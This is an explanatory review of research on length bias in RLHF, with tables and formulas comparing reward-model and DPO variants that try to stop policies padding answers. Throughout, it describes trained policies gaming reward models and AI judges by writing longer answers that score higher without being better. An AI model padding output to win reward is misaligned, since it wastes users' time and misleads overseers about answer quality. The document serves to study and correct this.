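Other attempts changed the reward model's training data. The researchers balanced the pairs by length and added mismatched pairs, in which the preferred answer responded to the question and the rejected one was taken from a different question. They also tried the training on low-confidence pairs described earlier.

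The table gives the average number of tokens, followed by the win rate against the standard RLHF policy. A win rate below 50% means the simulated annotators preferred the standard policy's answers.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 (42%) | 203 (42%) | 59 (37%) |
| Standard RLHF | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
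| Length penalty | training failed | training failed | 72 (44%) |
| Long answers omitted | 127 (48%) | training failed | training failed |
| Reward scaling | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Balanced data | no result | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
| Mismatched pairs added | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141 (44%) | 244 (44%) | 97 (50%) |

None of the changes to reinforcement learning kept answers at their original length. The length penalty came closest on RLCD, but on the other two datasets the reward stopped improving during training. The stronger KL penalty cut the WebGPT answers almost to their original length but had no effect on RLCD. It also reduced the gain in reward on WebGPT from 0.82 to 0.20 points, while the part of the gain that did not depend on length hardly changed, going from 0.02 to 0.03.

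Reward scaling on WebGPT gives some of the best evidence that the extra words were unnecessary. With it, answers averaged 128 tokens, about 100 fewer than the standard policy's, and the annotators liked them almost as much. If the annotators were biased towards length, the shorter answers may have been at least as good.

Balancing the data worked well on Stack. The new policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the original model, and won 57% of comparisons with standard RLHF. That win rate may be somewhat inflated, because the standard policy's answers ran into the length limit and some ended mid-sentence. Even so, the result shows that RLHF doesn't have to make answers longer. A reward model trained on balanced data can learn patterns other than length when the data contains ones it can pick up.

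On RLCD, balancing barely weakened the correlation between reward and length. The policy's answers still grew from 59 to 82 tokens, and the policy lost to standard RLHF. Balancing makes longer answers win about as often as shorter ones over the whole dataset, but length can still predict the label within particular groups of pairs. For example, longer answers may win on open questions and shorter ones on greetings, and a reward model could learn the first pattern and apply it too widely. Singhal and colleagues don't establish whether this happened on RLCD.

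Balancing can also discard useful information. On all three datasets, balancing made the reward model less accurate on held-out pairs. Lamparth and colleagues cite 2025 research in which it more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators had preferred the longer answer.

### A second observation

*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), from Fudan University, reported the same problem in the same month. The group trained reward models on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues and used them to score 4,000 answers. Longer answers tended to get higher rewards, although the correlations, from 0.18 to 0.39 depending on the model, were weaker than in the other study. This may be partly because the harmlessness half of the data often favours short refusals.

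Reinforcement learning lengthened the answers of every model tested. Answers from Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, became about 35% longer, while those from BLOOMZ, another open model, became only 2% to 5% longer. Yet of the three reward models, Alpaca's had the weakest correlation with length, which again suggests that this correlation is a poor guide to how much training will lengthen a model's answers.

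Shen and colleagues also trained a summarization policy with and without the KL penalty. The average summary length was 51 with the penalty and 220 without it. GPT-4 preferred the penalised run's summaries 58% of the time, so the extra length made the summaries worse even for an AI judge.

One of their results fits poorly with the length-only experiment, because in it rewarding length did not reproduce the benefits of RLHF. As part of a proposed remedy, they trained a small second reward model on deliberately garbled text so that it would learn mostly about length. When they trained Alpaca on this reward alone, its answers became about as long as under the ordinary reward. But a reward model from outside the project gave these answers an average score of 0.148, below both the ordinary RLHF answers (0.241) and the answers from before reinforcement learning (0.191).

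The two experiments differ in several ways. The small reward model was not a pure measure of length and could have taught the policy other bad habits. One experiment used a reward model for scoring, and the other used simulated annotators. At the least, the near match on WebGPT does not establish that length generally accounts for what RLHF achieves.

### How far the findings extend

Singhal and colleagues worked with small models and public data. Increasing their reward model from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters improved its accuracy only slightly. That is some evidence that size was not the main obstacle, but it is weak evidence about the far larger models and private datasets of commercial developers. Their main experiments also used only one reinforcement learning algorithm, though DPO lengthened answers on all three datasets in a smaller test.

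The reliance on AI judges makes the win rates less reliable, but it does not affect the growth in length or the correlations with reward, which were measured directly. A judge that likes long answers would make the length-only policy look better than it was and the shorter policies look worse. Human raters also tend to prefer longer answers, so they might not have resolved the question, but they could have shown whether the improvements mattered to people.

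Answers can still grow this way with newer models and reward models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, the researchers also trained Qwen3-4B, a smaller version of the model described earlier, against a reward model from 2025. Its average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult requests, grew from 1,139 to 2,374 tokens, and its score rose from 66.6 to 85.8. On AlpacaEval, its answers grew even more, from 737 to 1,993 tokens, but its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

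## Can the reward be changed so that length no longer pays?

The reward can be changed so that it no longer favors length, at least in experiments with small open models. Researchers have subtracted length from the reward, separated length from quality inside the reward model, corrected the scores after training, and rewritten the preference pairs. Policies trained on corrected rewards usually wrote less than policies trained on ordinary ones, and AI judges often rated their answers at least as highly. The difficulty is to stop rewarding padding while still rewarding useful detail.

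### Subtracting a penalty

The simplest correction is a length penalty:

adjusted reward = reward − α × length,

where α is the price of each extra token or character. Suppose a policy is writing a guide to rewiring a lamp. It could add a 100-character sentence telling the reader to unplug the lamp, which would raise the reward by 0.30. It could also add a 100-character closing remark that repeats earlier advice, which would raise the reward by 0.08 only because the answer is longer. These invented numbers show how the size of α decides which sentence pays.

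| α per character | Cost of 100 characters | Net gain from the warning | Net gain from the closing remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.08 |
| 0.0005 | 0.05 | +0.25 | +0.03 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| 0.004 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.32 |

Any α between 0.0008 and 0.003 removes the closing remark and keeps the warning. A larger α teaches the policy to leave out the warning too. Developers don't know these values in advance, and they differ between prompts. If a useful detail on another prompt adds only 0.05 for the same number of characters, no single α can keep that detail and remove the remark.

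The right α also depends on the reward model, because some reward models spread their scores much more widely than others. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) applied a penalty of 0.001 per character to eight reward models with a strong length bias and used each to rank 184 language models. The penalty had almost no effect with Eurus-RM-7B, but it made InternLM2-7B's ranking worse, lowering its correlation with AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking from 0.89 to 0.72.

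Reinforcement learning adds a further problem because the relation between length and reward shifts as the policy's answers change during training. Singhal and colleagues had tied their penalty to the spread of recent rewards. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used a fixed, tunable α instead. This penalty produced better answers at a given length, but the improvement was smaller than with the redesigned reward model described below. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found that a length penalty reduced length only to a limited extent in repeated rounds of DPO.

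Some newer designs penalize length only past a threshold. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a penalty for models that carry out multi-step tasks. It exempts the first 2,000 tokens of each turn, applies only to successful attempts, and cannot deduct more than 0.3 in total. A rule like this targets extreme length and would not affect a 120-word answer that should have been 40 words.

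The rescaled reward in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* did better on ordinary chat. By the end of training, Qwen3-8B's answers were almost their original length, and its score on Arena-Hard-Auto had risen from 77.2 to 92.8. The answers grew early in training, then shrank once the score had levelled off. The researchers interpret this as the policy first finding better answers and then removing what was redundant.

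### Separating length from quality inside the reward model

Two early projects changed the reward model itself, which a length penalty leaves as it is. They added a separate component to learn about length and discarded it before training the policy.

Shen and colleagues used the small reward model mentioned earlier, which learned mostly about length from garbled text. It had 560 million parameters, and the main reward model had 7 billion. During training they multiplied the two outputs:

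combined reward ∝ main reward × small model's reward.

The researchers trained both models together to predict which answer people had preferred. If the small model already accounts for what length can predict, the main model gains little by learning the same pattern. The researchers then discarded the small model and trained the policy on the main model's reward alone.

With the corrected reward, Alpaca's answers averaged 586 in length at the end of training instead of 689, so the correction prevented a little over half of their growth. Counting a tie as half a win, the corrected policy had a win rate against the ordinary one of 57% with human annotators and 60% with GPT-4. The outside reward model scored the corrected policy slightly lower, with an average of 0.221 compared with 0.241 for the ordinary one.

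The main reward model still had a length bias. The correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.18 to 0.14 for the Alpaca version and from 0.39 to 0.24 for the BLOOMZ version. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces the bias but may not eliminate it.

ODIN needs only one reward model, with two output layers that read the same internal representation of the answer. One layer produces a quality score and the other a length score. Training combines three aims:

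- The sum of the two scores should predict which answer people preferred, as in an ordinary reward model.
- The length score should correlate with the number of tokens, and the quality score should not. The loss for this is |correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length).
- The weights of the two output layers should be at right angles to each other, so that they draw on different features of the answer.

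The policy then trains on the quality score alone. *ODIN* tested this on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with about 22,000 preference pairs from the OpenAssistant dataset. The correlation between reward and length fell to −0.03, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

The separation was less clean than these figures make it look. ODIN scored the preferred answer higher in 82% of the test pairs where people preferred the longer answer, but in only 45% of those where they preferred the shorter one. The ordinary reward model's figures were 87% and 39%. People preferred the longer answer in about 66% of all the pairs, so ODIN must have scored the longer answer higher in about 73%, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. A correlation near zero is compatible with this because it is measured across answers to many different prompts. Short answers to simple questions can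 score as well as long answers to complex ones, even if the longer of two answers to the same question usually scores higher.

The researchers trained policies using two reinforcement learning algorithms and many different settings. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers to 300 open-ended prompts with the original model's answers, which averaged 220 tokens. To limit the effect of GPT-4's own length bias, the researchers compared each method's best score at each average length. From about 210 tokens upwards, ODIN's best policies beat the best ones trained on the ordinary reward, even when those were trained with a length penalty and a cap on the reward.

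Eight college students also judged ODIN better when they compared pairs of policies with similar average lengths, and its advantage grew as answers got longer. Their instructions listed brevity among the criteria, so their judgments didn't reflect only their own tastes. The comparison shows that ODIN gave better answers at a similar average length, but it doesn't measure how much the method shortens answers.

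### Estimating what length is worth

Retraining a reward model is expensive, and many developers use one that somebody else trained. Huang and colleagues therefore correct the scores afterwards. They assume that

reward = underlying quality + a bonus that depends only on length,

and estimate the bonus from a large batch of answers that the reward model has already scored. For each length, they find the average reward of answers that are about that long. The corrected gap between answers A and B is then

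r(A) − r(B) − [m(length of A) − m(length of B)],

where m is the estimated average reward at a given length.

Suppose 100-word answers have an average reward of 1.0 and 300-word answers have an average of 1.8. For one question, a 300-word answer scores 2.1 and a 100-word answer scores 1.6. The longer answer leads by 0.5, but the difference in length alone would predict a lead of 0.8. Subtracting that 0.8 puts the shorter answer ahead by 0.3, because it scored further above the average for its length.

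To estimate m, the preferred version of the method fits a short straight line around each length, giving more weight to answers close to that length and less to outliers. Correcting 300,000 scores this way took 30 seconds on one processor. The method assumes that, on average, longer answers are no better than shorter ones. If they are better, the calibration also subtracts the part of their score that reflects quality. For such cases, Huang and colleagues offer an adjustable constant that removes only part of the estimated bonus, but the developer has to decide how much.

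In a test of scoring alone, calibration improved 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. A length penalty reduced it only to 0.21, partly because it made some reward models favour short answers.

The researchers also trained policies with DPO. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, open models from Meta and Google, had each written five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. A reward model picked the best and worst answer to each prompt, and these served as the preferred and rejected answers in training. The table gives the average answer length in characters on AlpacaEval, followed by the length-controlled win rate.

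| Starting model and reward model | Before DPO | Original reward | Length penalty | Calibrated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 1,967 (23.9%) | 2,404 (41.8%) | 1,989 (50.0%) | 1,867 (51.4%) |
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 1,967 (23.9%) | 2,438 (41.0%) | 1,996 (48.4%) | 1,858 (50.5%) |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 1,521 (47.0%) | 2,365 (62.8%) | 1,491 (67.5%) | 1,798 (69.5%) |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 1,521 (47.0%) | 2,106 (63.2%) | 1,426 (66.3%) | 1,780 (70.5%) |

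Calibration produced the highest win rate in every row. With Llama, it also made answers slightly shorter than they had been before DPO. With Gemma, answers still grew by 17% to 18%, even though the reward had almost no overall correlation with length. The cruder penalty kept answers at their original length but lowered the win rate by two to four points. It isn't clear whether Gemma's extra text was useful.

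DPO also lowered the models' average score on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. For Gemma with the FsfairX reward model, the average fell from 63.7 to 58.9 under the original reward, but only to 60.8 under the reward calibrated for length.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also estimates the relation between length and reward, but uses the estimate to retrain the reward model. The method starts with an ordinary reward model that has a length bias. A small neural network then learns to predict that model's reward for each answer from the answer's length alone. In the last stage, the reward model trains on the preference pairs again, with an added loss that penalizes scores that correlate with the small network's predictions. The two models take turns training, eight steps at a time, to update the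 estimate as the bias changes.

In the fitted curve, reward rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly. A constant penalty per token would therefore be too small for short answers or too large for long ones. Zhao and colleagues also classify the calibration method as linear, though a series of short local fits can follow a curve.

They trained their reward models on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogues. The ordinary Gemma-2-9B reward model agreed with people 81% of the time when they preferred the longer answer and 48% when they preferred the shorter one. After the correction, these figures were 69% and 66%. Overall accuracy rose by about one point for Gemma and fell by less than half a point for Qwen2.5-7B.

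The researchers then had each reward model relabel 8,000 pairs and trained policies on the new labels with DPO. The table shows average tokens per answer and the length-controlled win rate against the starting model.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 254 (58.6%) | 267 (57.4%) |
| Length penalty | 227 (57.7%) | 250 (57.8%) |
| ODIN | 244 (58.9%) | 214 (58.0%) |
| Fitted curve | 174 (62.2%) | 189 (59.5%) |

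Answers were about 30% shorter with the fitted-curve reward than with the ordinary one, and the win rate without length control also rose, from 61.7% to 67.3% for Qwen and from 59.8% to 61.6% for Gemma. In a separate test without policy training, the reward models selected the best of eight sampled answers. The answers selected by the fitted-curve model averaged 125 tokens for Qwen and 123 for Gemma, compared with 148 and 179 for the ordinary model.

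A correlation can miss some patterns, such as high rewards for medium-length answers and low ones for everything else. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort answers into groups by length and add a loss whenever the distribution of rewards differs between any two groups. They measure this difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that compares whole distributions rather than just their averages. As the paper explains, a reward that ignores length must have the same distribution in every group, but this doesn't prove the reward is unbiased, because it could still change when someone pads a particular answer.

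### Changing the training pairs

The methods so far all have to infer the effect of length from answers that also differ in content. Rewriting the answers allows length and content to be changed separately. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. They used GPT-4o-mini to write versions that changed the length but kept the meaning, by adding or removing filler and repetition. It also wrote versions that kept the length but made the content worse, for example by replacing correct information. A classifier checked whether the versions with changed length had kept the original meaning.

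Kim and colleagues used the rewrites that kept the meaning to test for length bias. Suppose a reward model scores a long answer A above a short answer B. If it scores B higher once A is shortened without changing its meaning, the original ranking probably depended on length. They counted a pair as biased when more than half of such comparisons reversed the ranking, and 47% of the pairs met this criterion. The sample included only pairs where the longer answer had won, so the figure doesn't describe preference data in general.

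For each biased pair, they added training examples in which B beats the shortened A. They also added examples in which an original answer beats a worse one of the same length. This gave about 412,000 examples for training reward models based on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model.

The reward model's own scores ended up close to chance. On pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%. On the first version of RewardBench, its average rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, but its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 72% to 49%. All of these tests have two options, so random guessing would get about 50% and would also show no length bias.

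The policy results are much better. Before reinforcement learning, the policy's average length on AlpacaEval was 2,061. Training on the ordinary reward left it at 2,048, while training on the corrected reward reduced it to 1,118. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the win rate was 32.6% under the corrected reward, compared with 28.5% under the ordinary one, and the length-controlled win rate was 37.2%, compared with 19.0%. The corrected reward must have carried useful information about this policy's answers, even though it did little better than chance on the benchmark. Perhaps a 3-billion-parameter model makes more mistakes the longer it writes, so cutting its answers roughly in half improves them. When Kim and colleagues rebuilt ODIN on the same small model, the policy's answers were slightly shorter still, at 1,026, but its win rate fell to 11%, from 26% before reinforcement learning.

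The method also depends on the rewrites being faithful. Cutting a long answer to the length of a short one may remove something the reader needs. The new label comes from a change in the reward model's ranking, and no person checks that B is better.

In *Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) change the prompts rather than the answers. They first showed that some reward models depend little on the prompt, making the same choice in more than 85% of cases when each prompt was replaced with an unrelated one. The same models were no better than chance at telling which of two answers obeyed an instruction such as a word limit. These models had learned to favour longer answers without learning to compare length with what the user had asked for.

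Each of the new training pairs contains one answer and two requests. Suppose people preferred a 150-word explanation of vaccines to an 80-word one. The reward model learns to score the 150-word answer higher when the request is simply to explain vaccines than when it adds "in 100 words or less". It also learns to score the 80-word answer higher with the limit than without it. The loss is

−log σ(r(plain, preferred) − r(limit, preferred)) − λ log σ(r(limit, rejected) − r(plain, rejected)),

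where "plain" and "limit" are the two versions of the request and λ is usually 1.

Both sides of a comparison contain the same answer, so its length alone can't decide which side wins, and the reward model has to use the request. It still learns about quality, because the plain request always wins when paired with a preferred answer and always loses when paired with a rejected one. Cai and colleagues applied the method to reward models and, through a version of DPO, directly to policies. They report that it improved both judgments of quality and adherence to length instructions. Better adherence helps users who state a limit, but most requests don't include one.

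### When a longer answer deserves a higher reward

Many of these corrections aim for a reward unrelated to length. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that this is the wrong target because different questions need different amounts of text. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want plenty of detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy probably wants a direct answer. A correction that treats both requests alike will make the reward model less accurate on the first.

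Their own reward model has separate quality and length scores, as ODIN does, but keeps both. A third output layer reads the prompt and decides how much length should count:

reward = quality score + w(prompt) × length score.

Using Vicuna-7B and the WebGPT comparisons, they compared it with an ordinary reward model, a reward model trained on length-balanced data, and ODIN. They then trained a policy on each reward, and GPT-4o judged each result as a win, loss or tie against the policy trained on the ordinary reward.

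| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when people preferred the shorter answer | Errors when people preferred the longer answer | Policy's average length | Wins and losses against the ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 64.2% | 19.5% | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 37.2% | 44.3% | 125 | 25% and 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 39.1% | 45.1% | 206 | 28% and 31% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 46.6% | 30.5% | 228 | 37% and 28% |

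Before reinforcement learning, the policy's answers had an average length of 198. Balancing the data made them much shorter than that, and they lost to the ordinary policy's answers far more often than they won. With the adaptive reward, answers grew by 15%, about half as much as with the ordinary reward. A judge's preference for longer answers can't explain the adaptive-reward policy's lead over the ordinary policy, because the ordinary policy's answers were longer. That preference may have contributed to its advantage over ODIN.

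The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" if people preferred the longer answer and "length-neutral" if they preferred the shorter one. These labels depend on which answer won, not on how much text the question needed. If raters chose a padded answer because it looked thorough, the pair counts as length-sensitive, and a reward model that doesn't reward the padding is scored as wrong. Some of the accuracy that earlier methods lost may therefore have come from matching the raters' bias.

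Still, some evidence suggests that the adaptive model learned where length matters. On questions about academia, cooking, baking and law, it relied more on length where human ratings correlated more strongly with length, while ODIN's reliance stayed low throughout. The adaptive model's gain in accuracy over an ordinary reward model did not extend to Llama-3-8B, where it scored 63.3% against the ordinary model's 64.5%, but it was still more accurate than ODIN there. Zhao and colleagues express a similar doubt about their own method, since people often value detail and the right correlation between reward and length may not be zero.

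*One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes a narrower target than making the reward unrelated to length in general. It requires only that length make no difference between equally correct answers, so that a reward model never prefers a wrong answer because the right one is wordier or briefer. For each mathematics question, the researchers prepared a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect one. The requirement is easy to check in mathematics, because a solution can be shortened or padded and stay correct. It is harder to check for advice or explanations, where no answer key shows which sentences could be cut.

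## Do length-adjusted forms of direct preference optimization shorten answers?

DPO has no separate reward model to adjust, so researchers corrected for length by changing the training loss. Four new losses appeared in 2024. Two of them, R-DPO and LD-DPO, consistently produced shorter answers than ordinary DPO, and sometimes shorter than the model had written before training. SamPO usually shortened answers by less. SimPO, the best known of the four, produced longer answers than DPO in some experiments and shorter ones in others, so its better length-controlled scores don't show that it shortens answers.

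### How the DPO loss can favour length

DPO minimises the same loss as a reward model, −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), but calculates r from the policy itself:

r(answer) = β × log(policy's probability of the answer / starting model's probability of it).

Researchers call r the implicit reward. A language model writes one token at a time, and its probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the tokens. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

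r(answer) = β × sum over all tokens of log(policy's probability of the token / starting model's probability of it).

Suppose raters preferred a 200-token answer to a 50-token one, and training has so far made every token in both answers about 2% more likely. Each token adds about 0.02 to its answer's sum of log-probability ratios, so the sum is 4.0 for the long answer and 1.0 for the short one. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.4 and 0.1, and σ(0.3) gives a 57% probability that the long answer is preferred. The long answer leads only because it has four times as many tokens.

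If raters had preferred the 50-token answer, the same changes would give it a probability of 43%. The short answer would need a gain of 0.14 per token, seven times its current gain, to reach 57% with the long answer's gain unchanged.

The sum doesn't favour length in every pair. When the long answer is the rejected one, the policy can reduce the loss by making each of its 200 tokens slightly less likely. Part of the push towards length therefore comes from datasets in which the preferred answers tend to be longer. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, add that raising the probability of a long preferred answer teaches the policy to write it, but lowering the probability of a long rejected answer doesn't necessarily teach the policy to write the short one.

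### R-DPO: subtracting length inside the loss

Rafailov and colleagues had left open how over-optimisation would appear in DPO. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found that longer answers were one form of it. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogues and on Reddit summaries. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones in both the dialogues (79.6 tokens against 75.7) and the summaries (37.9 against 35.2). After DPO, the models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data, and lower values of β made them longer still.

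Their remedy, R-DPO, begins by adding a length penalty of α per token to the RLHF objective:

average reward − α × length − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The best policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp((reward − α × length) / β).

Solving for the reward gives

reward = β × log(policy's probability / starting probability) + α × length + a constant for the prompt.

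Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the constant, since both answers have the same prompt. The new loss is

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) + α × (length of preferred − length of rejected)).

The added term discourages length, despite its plus sign. When the preferred answer is longer, the term accounts for part of the raters' choice, so the policy learns less from the pair. In the example, an α of 0.01 adds 1.5 to the gap of 0.3 when the long answer is preferred. DPO scales each update by σ(−gap), so this factor falls from 0.43 to 0.14. If the short answer is preferred, the factor rises from 0.57 to 0.86. R-DPO would therefore give a pair that favours the short answer about six times the weight of one that favours the long answer.

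In Park and colleagues' experiments, R-DPO kept answers only slightly above their original length. GPT-4 compared the answers with the preferred ones in each dataset. R-DPO's win rate was slightly higher than DPO's on the dialogues and slightly lower on the summaries, but neither difference was statistically significant. A higher β also shortens answers, but it limits everything else the policy could learn. R-DPO's win rate was nearly 20% better on the dialogues and nearly 15% better on the summaries than that of high-β DPO runs with the same average answer length.

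The two losses also behaved differently during training. On the dialogues, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked at that point. R-DPO's win rate kept rising for two passes and ended higher than ordinary DPO's, with answers about half as long.

R-DPO left some length bias in the implicit reward. This reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the datasets, so checking only those answers would have missed the bias. On answers the trained policies wrote, length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance, with and without the length correction.

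### SimPO: averaging over tokens

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced the sum with an average and dropped the starting model from the formula:

r(answer) = (β / length) × log(policy's probability of the answer).

They also added a margin γ, by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − γ).

They generally recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5.

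Suppose the policy's log probability averages −1.0 per token in both of the earlier answers, a typical token probability of about 37%. With β at 2 and γ at 1, each answer has a reward of −2, whatever its length. The gap between the rewards is 0, so subtracting the margin gives −1, and σ(−1) is about 27%. To raise this to 50%, training has to make the preferred answer's average log probability per token 0.5 higher than the other's, whether raters preferred the long answer or the short one.

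Summing raw log probabilities would have given −200 for the long answer and −50 for the short one. If the long answer is preferred, training would have to raise its probability enormously to close this gap. If the short one is preferred, its lead is already so large that training on the pair would barely change the policy. Averaging removes both problems, but it doesn't reward brevity. A 500-token answer that averages −0.8 per token has a higher reward than a 50-token answer that averages −0.9. Longer answers tended to have higher averages under SimPO, with a rank correlation of 0.34 between length and average log probability, compared with 0.59 under DPO and 0.82 under SimPO without the averaging.

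Meng and colleagues compared the losses on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Before this training, the "base" versions had been fine-tuned only on example conversations, while the "instruct" versions were already chat models. For the last row, the researchers used a stronger reward model to choose the preference pairs. Each cell gives the average length of AlpacaEval answers in characters, then the raw and length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo.

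| Model | Before training | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 914 (6.2%, 8.4%) | 1,477 (12.5%, 15.1%) | 1,335 (12.8%, 17.4%) | 1,868 (20.8%, 21.4%) |
| Mistral instruct | 1,676 (14.7%, 17.1%) | 1,808 (24.9%, 26.8%) | 1,784 (24.5%, 27.3%) | 2,193 (34.8%, 32.1%) |
| Llama-3 base | 1,082 (4.6%, 6.2%) | 1,585 (15.5%, 18.2%) | 1,529 (14.4%, 17.6%) | 1,795 (20.3%, 22.0%) |
| Llama-3 instruct | 1,920 (25.3%, 26.0%) | 1,883 (37.9%, 40.3%) | 1,854 (37.8%, 41.1%) | 1,825 (40.5%, 44.7%) |
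| Llama-3 instruct, better labels | 1,920 (25.3%, 26.0%) | 2,000 (47.5%, 48.2%) | 1,933 (45.8%, 48.0%) | 1,777 (47.5%, 53.7%) |

SimPO had the highest length-controlled win rate in every row, but in the first three rows its answers were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's. On Mistral base, SimPO's answers were twice as long as before training. R-DPO's answers were 1% to 10% shorter than DPO's, a much smaller reduction than Park and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the researchers tuned each method for performance rather than brevity.

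Meng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SimPO exploits length very little, arguing that its length-controlled win rate is always higher than its raw one. In the second row, however, the length-controlled rate is lower, at 32.1% against 34.8%. Comparing the two rates is also a poor test of whether a method exploits length. In these results, the raw rate was usually higher when a method's answers averaged more than about 2,000 characters, regardless of the loss function. The difference mostly reflects whether a model writes more than the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, and a model that has doubled the length of its answers can still write less than that.

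The last row is the best evidence that SimPO can shorten answers. Its answers were 11% shorter than DPO's and 7% shorter than before training, and the two methods had the same raw win rate. But the model's score on a test of grade-school math problems fell from 78.5% to 57.4%. A lower learning rate kept the score at 77.9%, but the length-controlled win rate then reached only 38.8%. Gemma-2-9B did not have this trade-off.

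A more direct test of how averaging affects length is to remove it from SimPO. In three of four comparisons on the Mistral models, SimPO's answers were 18% to 21% shorter with averaging than without it, and in the fourth they were 6% longer. Averaging therefore tends to limit how much SimPO lengthens answers, even where they are still longer than DPO's.

Win rates can hide differences in how much detail readers want. In one example, the question was what language people in Argentina speak. After SimPO training, Llama-3 base answered in one sentence that it is Spanish, specifically Argentine Spanish. Llama-3 instruct, also trained with SimPO, added a numbered list covering pronouns, slang and accent, and a closing paragraph. Meng and colleagues present the second answer as better because it is more detailed and better formatted, but a reader who only wanted the name of the language might disagree.

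Developers can also keep DPO's comparison with the starting model and average it over the answer's tokens. *Limite 1B*, a technical report from November 2026, uses this version with β set to 5, because summing makes the reward gap partly reflect length. In the running example, both answers would have an implicit reward of 5 × 0.02, or 0.1. The effect on quality varies. Meng and colleagues found that averaging raised DPO's raw win rate on Mistral base from 12.5% to 17.7%, but lowered it on Mistral instruct from 24.9% to 20.9%. They attribute the difference to the data, since preferred answers were noticeably longer than rejected ones only in the base model's pairs.

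The effect on length also depends on hyperparameter tuning. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024), SimPO and length-normalized DPO both gave shorter answers than ordinary DPO when each method used its best settings, and SimPO's were the shortest. This advantage faded as less successful settings were included. Across the best quarter of settings, length-normalized DPO produced more very long answers than ordinary DPO.

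### SamPO and LD-DPO: changing which tokens count

SamPO keeps DPO's sum but takes the same number of tokens from each answer. In the running example, it would pick 50 of the long answer's 200 tokens at random and add up only those, so both answers would score 1.0. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, prefer this to averaging because it preserves the variation between tokens.

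They also tested whether the loss causes problems that an imbalance in the data doesn't explain. From UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, they drew 27,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and 27,000 in which it was shorter, and trained the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 on each set. With DPO, the average score on five benchmarks was 51.0 after training on the first set and 40.6 after training on the second, and the scores on a test of following instructions were 37.9 and 6.0. With SamPO, the two averages were 50.8 and 49.7. DPO learned badly from pairs that favoured the shorter answer, and equalising the token counts prevented most of the drop in the average score.

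Their explanation is less convincing than the experiment. They argue that a long preferred answer has an inflated reward and so contributes more to training. A longer answer does add more terms to each update, but DPO also makes the update smaller as the reward gap grows. The formula alone isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

On AlpacaEval, Lu and colleagues obtained the following results. Lengths are in tokens, followed by the raw and length-controlled win rates.

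| Model | Before training | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 13B | 262 (5.1%, 10.0%) | 372 (10.7%, 15.0%) | 250 (7.5%, 13.4%) | 336 (5.2%, 7.8%) | 339 (11.8%, 17.6%) |
| Llama-3 instruct | 421 (22.6%, 22.9%) | 422 (23.3%, 23.2%) | 377 (24.0%, 27.4%) | 375 (26.8%, 31.3%) | 375 (29.0%, 32.0%) |

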